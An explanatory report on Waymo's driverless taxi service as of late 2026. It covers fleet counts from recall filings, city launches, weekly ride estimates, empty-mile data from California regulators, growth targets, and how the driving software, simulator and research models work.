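# Waymo's robotaxi service at 4,000 vehicles and half a million weekly rides

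## What Waymo is and how its service grew

Waymo is an American company that develops self-driving technology and uses it to run a taxi service. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, although outside investors hold a share. In September 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and gave about half a million paid rides a week. In a few of those cities, only people from a waiting list could ride.

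Waymo's cars are robotaxis, taxis that carry passengers with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo calls the sensors, computers and software that drive the car the Waymo Driver. It installs this system in other manufacturers' cars rather than building its own, and most of the fleet consists of Jaguar's electric I-Pace. A second model, the Ojai, began carrying the public in August 2026. It is an electric minivan that the Chinese carmaker Geely builds under its Zeekr brand.

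"Driverless" here means that nobody in the car drives or sits ready to drive. Many people still work on the service. Some clean, charge and repair the cars, and others help remotely when a car gets stuck. The word excludes test drives with what the industry calls a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

Waymo's cars differ from the driver-assistance systems that carmakers sell to private buyers. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation anywhere a person could drive). At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a person constantly watches the road. At Level 3, the person may look away in some conditions but must take over when alerted. Waymo's cars work at Level 4, so within a defined area and set of conditions they need no human to take over and must reach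 a safe stop on their own if something goes wrong.

Unlike a Level 4 car, a Level 2 car relies on the person behind the wheel to catch the software's mistakes, though the two can look much alike on an easy stretch of road. The best-known Level 2 system is probably Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as used in customers' cars.

### One ride, from booking to drop-off

To request a ride, a passenger enters a destination in a phone app. Waymo picks up and drops off passengers only within a mapped part of a city, called the service area. Service areas vary widely in size. The one in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles when Waymo announced rides to the city's airport in October 2026, while the one in Phoenix covered about 350. Most trips are short. The average ride in California was 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles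 Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The analysis uses data from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides in the state.

A car then drives itself to the pickup point with nobody aboard. These are empty miles, as are the miles a car drives with no ride assigned. The passenger may take any seat except the driver's, and presses a button to start the ride. The steering wheel turns by itself, and a screen shows some of what the sensors detect. Other buttons let the passenger call for help, lock the doors or have the car pull over, but most rides finish without anyone using them. Some places have fixed drop-off points. The Las Vegas airport, for example, has set aside zones for autonomous vehicles at two of its terminals.

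Occasionally a car stops or its software can't determine how to proceed, and the car requests remote assistance. A worker in the United States or the Philippines offers guidance, which the software can reject, but doesn't steer the car. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter, or about 4 for every 100 rides. That total seems to include stops made while cars were driving without passengers, so passengers would experience fewer than 4 per 100 rides.

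After the drop-off, the trip counts as one paid ride, however many people were in the car. The car then goes to another pickup or returns to a depot for charging, cleaning and repairs. *Hundreds Of Waymo Vehicles To Be Added In Nashville Fleet* (Byrom, 2026) describes an 80,000-square-foot depot near the Nashville airport, due to open that October, where staff would house, monitor and service the cars. Other companies do much of this work. Waymo lists Flexdrive, owned by the ride-hailing company Lyft, and Moove as the firms that clean and maintain its American fleet, and it has separate partners for charging.

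In most cities, passengers book through Waymo's own app. In Austin and Atlanta they book through Uber, and Waymo will not launch its own app there until January 2028, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*. In Phoenix, Uber's app offered Waymo cars for three years alongside Waymo's own app. That arrangement ended in June 2026, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*.

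Lyft's role has grown. Tamburin and Muller (2026) reported in *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville* that Nashville became the first city where people could call a Waymo on the Lyft app. Waymo's own app also works there. Waymo seems willing to take customers from a partner's app as long as it can also reach them directly, and the Uber deal in Austin and Atlanta looks more and more like the exception.

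### From a Google project to 15 cities

Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009. Several of the engineers came from Stanford University, where they had built autonomous cars for races that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held in 2005 and 2007. The team's first task at Google was to drive ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes in converted Toyota Priuses. Waymo says that within months the team had driven more autonomous miles than anyone before it.

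On October 20, 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo (2016) described this as the world's first fully self-driven car ride. The ride was a demonstration with a passenger the team knew, and a public service was still five years away. In December 2016, Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, a separate company under Alphabet.

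Waymo's first customers were in Phoenix. The company invited residents to try its cars in 2017 and launched a commercial service, Waymo One, in December 2018, using Chrysler Pacifica hybrid minivans. Waymo calls this the world's first commercial autonomous ride-hailing service, although safety drivers still sat in some of the cars. Robotaxi service in the present sense is better dated to October 2020, when Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in its Phoenix service area.

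Expansion was slow for several years after that. In San Francisco, Waymo began carrying selected riders in August 2021 and didn't drop the waiting list until June 2024. It dropped the Los Angeles waiting list in November 2024, having first limited rides there to employees and then to people on the list. During the same years, Waymo retired its hybrid minivans, which left it with an all-electric fleet of I-Paces, and closed its self-driving truck business to concentrate on taxis. It also lost its main American competitor when Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, suspended its service in 2023 after one of its cars was in a serious accident in San Francisco.

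Waymo opened its service in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, then expanded faster in 2026. In February 2026 it was still reporting rides from six metropolitan areas (Waymo, 2026). By early September it had reached 14 cities with the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Las Vegas became the 15th city later that month.

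Cities also move through the stages faster than they used to. San Diego and Tampa went from their first public riders to open access in about six weeks. San Francisco took almost three years, though Waymo spent part of that time waiting for state permits. Waymo is also expanding its existing service areas, and at the end of October 2026 it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five of its markets. It has announced services outside the United States, including in London, Tokyo, Madrid, Toronto and Munich, but had opened none of them by the end of October.

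### Paid rides per week

Waymo tends to announce its weekly ride count when it passes a round number, so public figures exist for only a few dates. The earliest commonly cited figure is from May 2024, when the company was giving more than 50,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The Star's *Waymo’s robotaxis make 50,000 trips per week in the US* (2024) put that at around 300 an hour. By August the number had doubled, The Verge reported in *Waymo hits 100K*. Alphabet's quarterly results gave a figure of 250,000 for April 2025, according to CNBC's *Waymo reports 250,000 paid robotaxi rides per week in U.S*. In March 2026 Waymo posted on X that it was giving more than 500,000, which Oh reported in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

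| Month | Paid rides a week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | more than 50,000 | The Star |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | *Waymo hits 100K* |
| April 2025 | more than 250,000 | CNBC |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 | Waymo |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | Oh |

That is a tenfold rise in less than two years. In 2025 Waymo gave 15 million rides, more than three times as many as in 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that growth in weekly rides slowed from about 12 percent a month between August 2024 and April 2025 to roughly 5 percent a month between April 2025 and February 2026. The number of weekly rides added each month fell less sharply, because Waymo added 150,000 in each period and the second was only a month or so longer.

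The last step in the table looks like a sharp acceleration, with 100,000 more weekly rides in seven weeks. Some of that may be due to rounding, because "more than 400,000" is a minimum and the true figure in February could have been well above it.

The published number has hardly changed since March. FutureSearch notes that Alphabet gave no weekly figure when it presented its results in July and October 2026. In November, Waymo was still describing its service as more than half a million trips a week, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo (2025) had said in its review of 2025 that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. "More than half a million" could mean 510,000 or 700,000, so the phrase doesn't show how far the service has fallen behind that forecast.

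The data for California are better because the CPUC collects actual trip counts there. Hubbard finds about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, the busiest month Waymo has recorded in the state and 50 percent above September 2025. If the national total was close to half a million, California accounted for about 70 percent of rides. But weekly rides in the state fell from their previous peak in April to an average of about 288,000 in July and August, and the September figure was only about 8 percent above that peak.

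The dip coincided with a break in freeway service. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. Hubbard treats the pause as a likely cause, although the trip counts can't rule out an ordinary summer lull. The same question will come up with later trip counts, because in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city it serves.

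### Other robotaxi operators

Waymo's American competitors are at an earlier stage. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring each car from the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it began sending some cars out without one, so counts of Tesla's robotaxis are comparable with Waymo's only if they separate cars with an employee from those without. Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, builds its own vehicle with no steering wheel and began offering the public free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025. The operators closest to Waymo in size are Chinese. Apollo Go, run by the internet company Baidu, reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, a level Waymo had reached that April. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. These Chinese figures are about a year older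 than Waymo's total of 4,000 cars, and robotaxi fleets can triple in a year, so the figures don't reliably show who was ahead in autumn 2026.

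## How the vehicles, cities and rides are counted

The figure of 4,000 cars comes from journalists and safety recalls, the list of 15 cities from Waymo's own map, and the figure of half a million weekly rides from Waymo's March 2026 post. Dividing one figure by another, for example to get rides per car, mixes data from different months.

### Vehicles

Waymo rarely publishes the size of its fleet. In May 2025, however, it reported having 1,500 cars and said it would add 2,000 more by 2026, according to CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*.

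Recall filings are better evidence of the fleet's size. A manufacturer that recalls a product in the United States must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, how many units the defect may affect. Waymo recalls its driving system rather than the car, and a fault in the shared software usually affects every driverless car in the fleet. Waymo owns all the cars and knows what software each one runs, so it can give an exact count.

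The commonly cited figure of 3,067 cars comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), about cars that drove past stopped school buses. Waymo submitted the report in December 2025 but had updated the software in all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17, so the count dates from mid-November. The lag was longer for a May 2025 recall notice from NHTSA (2025), which lists 1,212 cars that Waymo had finished repairing by December 26, 2024. Two earlier counts are 444 cars, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), and 672, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024).

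Three sources give counts of Waymo's vehicles for 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars as of April 20. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from June, covers 3,871. It includes only cars with the fifth-generation Waymo Driver that could use freeways without a driver, so the whole fleet was larger. In November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted 4,488 and described them as all of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

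| Period the count describes | Cars | Waymo Driver generation |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 444 | Fifth |
| June 2024 | 672 | Fifth |
| Late 2024 | 1,212 | Fifth |
| November 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth |
| May–June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth, freeway-capable cars only |
| About September 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth |

The date in the last row comes from a Chinese report on the recall notice, 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). It describes the 4,488 cars as those with software older than an update of September 17, 2026. The count may date from late September or early October, because new software takes time to reach every car. A release dated August 20, 2025, for example, was not in wide use until mid-September. The count is about 12 percent above the 4,000 that newspapers reported in October.

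Part of that gap may come from rounding, and part from differences in which cars are counted. A recall covers every car that can drive without a person, including cars in the repair shop or testing in cities where Waymo hasn't opened yet. It leaves out cars that can only drive with a safety driver aboard.

Estimates for individual cities give a third figure. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a table that Bloomberg compiled at the start of September, listing more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The table gives numbers for ten cities, which add up to 3,600. It gives only "dozens" for the other four, and Herger's total of at least 3,800 seems to allow about 50 for each. Most of the entries are minimums, so the table is compatible with a fleet of 4,488.

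The recall counts also show how fast the fleet is growing. Waymo added 724 cars between mid-November 2025 and April 20, 2026, and 697 between then and mid-September, or roughly 140 a month in both periods. During most of 2025 it added slightly more, roughly 150 to 180 a month. Because the number of cars added each month has been fairly steady, the fleet's percentage growth has slowed. FutureSearch calculates growth of 16 percent from June to November 2026 by comparing 3,871 with 4,488, but that overstates the growth because the June figure leaves out the sixth-generation cars.

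### Cities

Reports from August and September 2026 put Waymo in 11, 13, 14 or 15 cities, mostly because they count as of different dates. Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported ten markets in March, four of which had opened in February. FutureSearch counts 11 in April, and by elimination the new one was Nashville. The number stayed at 11 until early September, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought it to 14.

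Herger's figure of 13 metropolitan areas appears to be a mistake, because the table below it has 14 rows. Herger then added San José to make 15, but San José is part of the San Francisco Bay Area. If it were counted separately, every other town the cars serve there could be too.

The number of states also suggests that Las Vegas is the fifteenth city. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts Waymo in 15 cities across eight states as of September. The 14 cities in Bloomberg's table are in seven states: Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Tennessee and Texas. Las Vegas would add Nevada as the eighth, but San José would not add a state because California is already counted.

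| City | Opened | Cars, September 2026 | Service area, square miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 | more than 500 | 350 |
| San Francisco | June 2024 | more than 1,200 | more than 330 |
| Los Angeles | November 2024 | more than 900 | more than 120 |
| Austin | 2025 | more than 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | 2025 | more than 200 | more than 100 |
| Miami | by early February 2026 | more than 200 | 100 |
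| Dallas | February 2026 | 100 | 50 |
| Houston | February 2026 | more than 50 | 50 |
| Orlando | February 2026 | more than 50 | 60 |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | dozens | more than 60 |
| Nashville | by April 2026 | more than 100 | 60 |
| Denver | September 2026 | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | September 2026 | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | September 2026 | dozens | 50 |
| Las Vegas | September 2026 | no estimate | 24 (October) |

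For the first three cities, the table gives the month when anyone in the service area could ride without a waiting list. For the later cities, it gives the date when the first public riders could use the service, though in some places they came from a waiting list. San Francisco could reasonably have an earlier date, because Waymo started full commercial service there in August 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that the Los Angeles service area was 80 square miles when it opened to everyone, so it has grown by at least half since then.

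The number of cities is a poor measure of the service's size, because San Francisco and Los Angeles have more than half of the cars in Bloomberg's table and eight of the other cities have about 100 or fewer each. The number is useful for checking Waymo's plans. In February 2026 the company said it would expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year, including some abroad (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had opened nine of them by the end of October, all in the United States. Its map then listed 15 more American cities as "up next".

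Waymo's California permit covers a much larger area than its cars serve. In August 2026 the CPUC extended Waymo's fare-charging authority to 18 California counties, which cover roughly 40,000 square miles and have 25 million residents, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. By Bloomberg's figures, Waymo's service areas in the state total about 500 square miles. Waymo's reports to the CPUC have expanded to match the permit and now list 6,298 census tracts instead of 1,796. Hubbard points out that the public version of the data doesn't show where in this reporting area people rode.

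### Rides in California and in the rest of the country

Waymo and Alphabet have published no national figure newer than March's half million weekly rides, so outsiders have made their own estimates. Herger estimated 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, by scaling up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area, which has just under a third of the cars. But Waymo gives about 1.4 million rides a month in all of California. Scaling up by the state's share of the cars instead gives about 2.5 million rides a month, or some 570,000 a week. Even this lower figure depends on cars elsewhere being as busy as those in California.

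FutureSearch estimates that Waymo gives between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week. The estimate is based partly on the distance the cars drive without a human at the wheel, which rose from about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. The range is plausible, but miles are a poor guide to rides. In California, Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides.

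The California figures come from Waymo's filings with the CPUC. Waymo claims confidentiality for much of the data, but monthly totals for trips, passengers and miles are public. They show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, a site that tabulates the filings, lists 1,016,546 for September 2025. The total for the third quarter of 2026 was 4.08 million rides, 53 percent more than a year earlier. Hubbard considers the increase a little inflated because protests in Los Angeles had reduced rides in the summer of 2025.

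Not every ride in the CPUC data is paid. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that 95.5 percent of Waymo's trips in the last quarter of 2025 had a fare. If the share was similar in September 2026, the 357,000 weekly rides in California included about 341,000 paid ones. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* found an average of 1.4 people per trip in the filings from August 2023 to December 2025.

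California's apparent share of about 70 percent in September compares a new state count with a national figure that was six months old. March allows a better comparison because state and national figures are both available for that month. Platform Aeronaut lists at least 1,363,071 trips in California in March, or about 308,000 a week. That is 62 percent of the 500,000 weekly rides Waymo announced, or 59 percent after a correction for free rides.

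The share is unlikely to have then risen to 70 percent by September, because between those months Waymo opened in Nashville, Denver, Tampa and Las Vegas, but only in San Diego within California. More likely, the national total has passed 500,000 and Waymo hasn't published a new figure. If California still accounted for 62 percent of rides in September, the total was about 580,000 a week. This estimate is rough because the 500,000 is a round number, the March trip count is a minimum, and nobody outside Waymo knows how fast the newer cities are growing.

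### Rides per car

Dividing rides by cars shows how hard the fleet works, but the answer depends a good deal on which numbers go in.

| Rides a week | Cars | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (March 2026) | 3,067 (November 2025) | 23 |
| 500,000 (March 2026) | 3,791 (April 2026) | 19 |
| 500,000 (if unchanged in September) | 4,000 (newspaper figure) | 18 |
| 500,000 (if unchanged in September) | 4,488 (recall count) | 16 |
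| 580,000 (estimate for September) | 4,488 (recall count) | 18 |

The figure of 23 is too high because it divides March's rides by the number of cars in the previous November. The second row pairs numbers only a few weeks apart, so 19 is probably the most reliable figure here. The estimate of 580,000 rides implies almost no change in rides per car since the spring, whereas the first and third rows, taken at face value, imply a drop of a fifth.

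These averages cover all cars capable of driverless operation, including those that are charging, under repair or not yet in service, so a car that carries the public all day must do more than 19 rides.

California's cars seem to be busier than the rest. In September they gave about 51,000 rides a day. Bloomberg's table has at least 2,150 cars in the state, if San Diego's "dozens" means about 50, so each car gave up to 24 rides a day. That leaves about 1,650 cars in the other cities. Each of those gave about 12 rides a day if the national total was 500,000 rides a week, or about 19 if it was 580,000.

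The city table also leaves out nearly 700 of the cars in the recall. If they were all outside California, the figure for the other cities drops to between 9 and 14, and if they were all in California, the state's figure drops to 18. The gap between California and the other cities could therefore be very large or disappear. A moderate gap seems most likely, since California has Waymo's two biggest markets and many of the other cities opened only in 2026, some with waiting lists. Data like the CPUC's from Texas or Arizona would show how large the gap is.

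In California, the time between trips also indicates how busy the cars are. Abdelhalim found that by the end of 2025 a car waited about 18 minutes between dropping off one passenger and starting the next trip, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes since August 2023. Waits got shorter over that period even as Waymo added cars.

### Empty miles

Waymo reports its California mileage to the CPUC in three parts: miles with no ride assigned, miles on the way to a pickup, and miles with a passenger. For March 2026, Platform Aeronaut lists 2.43 million miles with no ride assigned, 1.35 million to pickups and 5.32 million with passengers. The first two categories, both driven without passengers, made up 42 percent of that month's mileage.

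Abdelhalim found that only 36 percent of miles had a passenger in August 2023, the first month of full commercial service. The share rose as Waymo added cars and customers, because the nearest free car tended to be closer to the next pickup. It levelled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. Miles driven to pickups kept falling slowly as a share of the total, while miles with no ride assigned fluctuated without a clear trend.

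Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard calculates that 47.9 percent of those miles were driven without a rider, up from 41.1 percent in the second quarter. Total mileage rose by about 5.1 million, and about 4.4 million of the additional miles were empty. There were about 3.9 empty miles per ride, up from 2.8 in the previous quarter, and the average passenger trip was 4.25 miles long.

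Most of the change was in miles with no ride assigned, which rose by 50 percent in a single quarter. That rules out one simple explanation, that customers were just farther from the cars. Hubbard suggests three others, and more than one of them may be true:

- Waymo kept adding cars through a weak July and August, so more of them had nothing to do.
- Waymo was preparing new territory in the state, and cars driving there would have no ride assigned.
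- The summer's pause in freeway service left cars badly spread across the region.

The public data aren't enough to choose between these explanations. A surplus of cars should mean fewer rides per car, but Waymo doesn't publish a monthly fleet size for California. The national fleet grew by about a tenth from one quarter to the next, less than the 18 percent rise in California miles. If the state's fleet grew at the same rate, the average car must also have driven farther. The location of the empty miles would show whether Waymo was preparing for new areas, but the published totals don't include it. If the freeway explanation is right, the empty share should fall again in the fourth quarter, but that test won't be clean because Waymo suspended freeway rides again in November.

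Human-driven ride-hailing cars have the same problem. Abdelhalim cites a 2019 estimate that they drive more than 40 percent of their miles without a paying passenger. Waymo was at about that level until the middle of 2026, so removing the driver hadn't noticeably changed the share of empty miles. Waymo's third-quarter figure looks worse, but the two can't be compared precisely because the 2019 estimate is a minimum and comes from a different service and period.

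### The growth targets

Waymo has a public target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Levin reported that one of the company's two chief executives repeated it to Bloomberg in March. Waymo also has an unofficial target for cars.

The news outlet Semafor reported in October that Waymo wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and plans to pay for them partly with $5 billion it had just borrowed (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The intermediate goal is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Collins, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). Semafor's sources were people familiar with the plans, and Waymo didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

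Waymo's targets for the end of 2026, a million weekly rides and 8,000 cars, work out to about 18 rides per car per day, roughly the current rate. In effect, Waymo was planning to double its cars and rides without increasing the number of rides per car. At the same rate, 20,000 cars would give 2.5 million rides a week.

Waymo would have to add about 1,000 cars a month, seven times its monthly rate in the spring and summer, to get from 4,488 in mid-September to 8,000 by the end of December. It would have to reach that rate almost immediately and keep it up through 2027 to get from 8,000 to 20,000. Waymo roughly kept its earlier promise of 3,500 cars, which it passed between November 2025 and April 2026, but that required much slower growth. The plan depends on new models. Stumpf notes that Hyundai has said it will build "tens of thousands" of its electric Ioniq 5 for Waymo, and FutureSearch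 expects the first to join the fleet in December.

If the fleet keeps growing by 140 cars a month instead, it will have about 5,000 cars at the end of 2026. A million rides a week would then mean 29 rides per car per day, more than the highest estimate for California. Rides are also growing too slowly to reach a million a week by then. At 5 percent a month, FutureSearch's estimate for the period up to February, March's 500,000 weekly rides would become about 780,000 by the end of December.

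Waymo will almost certainly miss the ride target. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that two recalls followed within days of the state's freeway ban in November. FutureSearch expects Alphabet's next results, due in late January or early February 2027, to show about 650,000 rides a week, and gives a one-in-ten chance of a figure above 880,000. The fleet plan for 2027 is harder to judge because it depends on factories whose output is still unproven. Even if the cars arrive on time, ridership may not rise immediately. In California last summer, Waymo's cars drove millions of extra miles, most of them without passengers.

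## How the car drives and when people help it

A Waymo car's software repeats the same cycle while the car is driving. It works out what the sensors have detected, predicts what other road users will do, chooses a path and checks that path before the car follows it. An unprotected left turn, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, involves every part of the cycle. Suppose a Waymo car is about to make one at dusk. The light is green, a van is approaching from the other direction, and a cyclist is riding in the bike lane some way behind the van.

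### What each sensor measures

Cameras capture color and fine detail, so the car relies on them to recognize a green traffic light or read a sign. But they need light from the surroundings, and glare, raindrops, dirt or ice can spoil the picture. Images also don't measure distance directly, so the software has to estimate it.

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. This produces a 3D cloud of points that shows where a cyclist is, even in the dark. But lidar can't tell a red light from a green one, and rain, snow and road spray weaken its signal. Highly reflective signs can also distort the points near them. Waymo (2026) says it redesigned its newest lidar to cope better with spray and reflective signs, but gives no measurements of the improvement.

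Radar does the same job with radio waves, which pass through fog, dust and heavy rain. It measures an object's speed as well as its distance. Ordinary car radar gives a coarse picture, in which a bicycle can look much like a signpost. Waymo uses a more detailed type called imaging radar. The cars also have microphones, which can often pick up a siren and its direction before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

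During the left turn, the cameras show the green light, lidar gives the cyclist's position and radar gives the cyclist's speed. None of these sensors can reliably detect a cyclist completely hidden behind the van, so the car may have to wait until the van has passed.

### The prebuilt map

Waymo maps an area in detail before it carries passengers there. Automotive Dive reported that the software matches the map with live sensor data to determine exactly where the car is. At the intersection, the map shows the shape of the lanes, including the bike lane that the turn will cross, so the software can focus on what is moving or new.

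Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior", a starting assumption that the software weighs together with what the sensors detect. If a work crew has put up a temporary stop sign since the last map update, the car has to obey it even though it isn't on the map. Waymo says an automated system updates its maps continuously. Construction zones are still hard for any car with a prebuilt map, because the cones don't match the mapped lanes.

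### From detection to a chosen path

Self-driving systems used to consist of many separate programs, such as one to find pedestrians and another to read traffic lights. Engineers could inspect each part, but the parts passed only limited information to each other. Some newer systems, called end-to-end, use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands.

Waymo's design is somewhere in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, with three main components:

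- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and identifies objects. It's the fast part of the system.
- The driving VLM is a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and it handles unusual scenes that need more interpretation.
- The world decoder takes the output of the other two, predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.

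Waymo trains these components together, so an error in the final path can lead to adjustments anywhere in the model. Between the components, the model still produces a readable list of objects and lanes, which other software can use to check the model's output.

Waymo says VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have a poor sense of space, so the VLM would contribute little to the left turn. Waymo's example of where it helps is a vehicle burning beside an open lane, where the VLM can signal that the car should take another route even though the lane is clear. Another example is a police officer directing traffic by hand. The ability to follow an officer's signals is evidently unreliable, since the larger of Waymo's two November 2026 recalls concerned cars that might not stop for them.

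*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the prediction step in much more detail. Its model is a research version, and Waymo hasn't said how closely the software in its cars resembles it. The model receives the layout of the road, the recent state of the traffic lights and the last 5 seconds of everyone's movement, and predicts how everyone will move over the next 11 seconds. A cyclist riding at 15 mph would cover about 240 feet in that time.

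The model works much like a language model, which writes a sentence by choosing one word after another from a fixed vocabulary, except that its vocabulary consists of small movements. At each time step, it chooses a movement for each of eight road users, including the Waymo car, based on what all eight did in earlier steps. If the car starts to turn at one step, the model can predict that a cyclist will brake at the next. A model that predicted each road user separately would miss this interaction.

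To choose a path in simulation, the researchers had the model generate 128 possible paths for the car and gave each one a score:

score = average distance from all the paths − α × (progress along the route − average progress)

The chosen path is the one with the lowest score. The first term favors a typical path over an outlier, so if most of the 128 paths wait for the cyclist, the chosen one probably will too. The second term rewards progress, and the number α sets how strongly. The car takes gaps that a careful driver would leave if α is too high, and holds up traffic if it's too low. The simulated car followed the chosen path for only a tenth of a second before the model generated 128 new ones, so it could quickly change its plan from turning to waiting.

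A separate validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it, and can block a turn that would cut across the cyclist. Waymo regards this layer as the main safeguard against errors in the large model. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still make things up, and that a car can't start over after a mistake the way a chatbot user can. That is a sound argument for an independent check, but Waymo hasn't published how often the layer rejects a path or misses a bad one, so outsiders can't tell how much safety it adds.

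### How Waymo trains and tests the software

Waymo (2024) first described the foundation model as an opportunity, in an October post about its use of AI. By December 2025, the company was presenting it as the basis of three systems: the Driver, which controls the car; the Simulator, which creates virtual traffic; and the Critic, which grades the driving. For each system, Waymo trains a large "teacher" model and then a smaller "student" model to reproduce the teacher's output. The teachers are too big to run in a car, so a student does the driving.

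Waymo trains the Driver on both recorded and simulated driving. It once relied mainly on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human-driven mileage. The Critic searches the driverless trips for poor decisions, such as braking too hard for a cyclist. Waymo then generates better responses to the same situations, trains the Driver on them and tests the new version in simulation before releasing it. Waymo also trains the Driver in the simulator through reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes its actions.

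A simulator that only replays recordings is of limited use. If the simulated car turns earlier than the real one did, the recorded cyclist still follows the same path, perhaps straight into the car. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to what the car does.

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates entire scenes. Waymo built it by adapting Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos, to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road and the traffic, or send the car down a different route from the one it took. For example, they could take a recorded left turn and test whether the car could safely have gone ahead of a cyclist. The model can also turn ordinary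 dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected.

This lets Waymo rehearse events that its cars have rarely or never met, including a tornado and an elephant in the road. The published scenes look convincing, but Waymo gives no measure of how well a car's performance in them predicts its performance on real streets.

Sharing one foundation model also carries a risk. If the model gets something wrong about cyclists, the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic could all share the error, and simulated tests might not reveal it. Waymo acknowledges the general problem when it warns that without a good Critic, the Driver could be "grading its own homework". Real trips and human reviewers are the best protection, and Waymo uses both. It also says that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace experience with nobody at the wheel.

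### What Waymo's research papers measured

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a general-purpose AI model could drive. They adapted a small version of Gemini to take in camera images, a simple instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent movements, but no lidar, radar or detailed map. The model wrote the car's future positions as text, and the researchers measured how far these were from the path a human driver had taken.

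Over five seconds, EMMA's predicted path had an error of 0.68 meters. Two earlier Waymo models, MotionLM and Wayformer, had errors of 0.70 and 0.63 meters, although they received far richer input, much of it derived from lidar. EMMA beat both only after it was trained on a much larger Waymo dataset of about 200,000 hours of driving, which reduced its error to 0.61 meters. The error fell to 0.54 meters when the model also had to state its reasoning before giving a path.

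In a separate test, stating the reasoning improved planning by 6.7 percent. Naming a high-level decision, such as keeping a low speed, helped most. Identifying important nearby objects also helped, but describing the weather and general scene made no difference.

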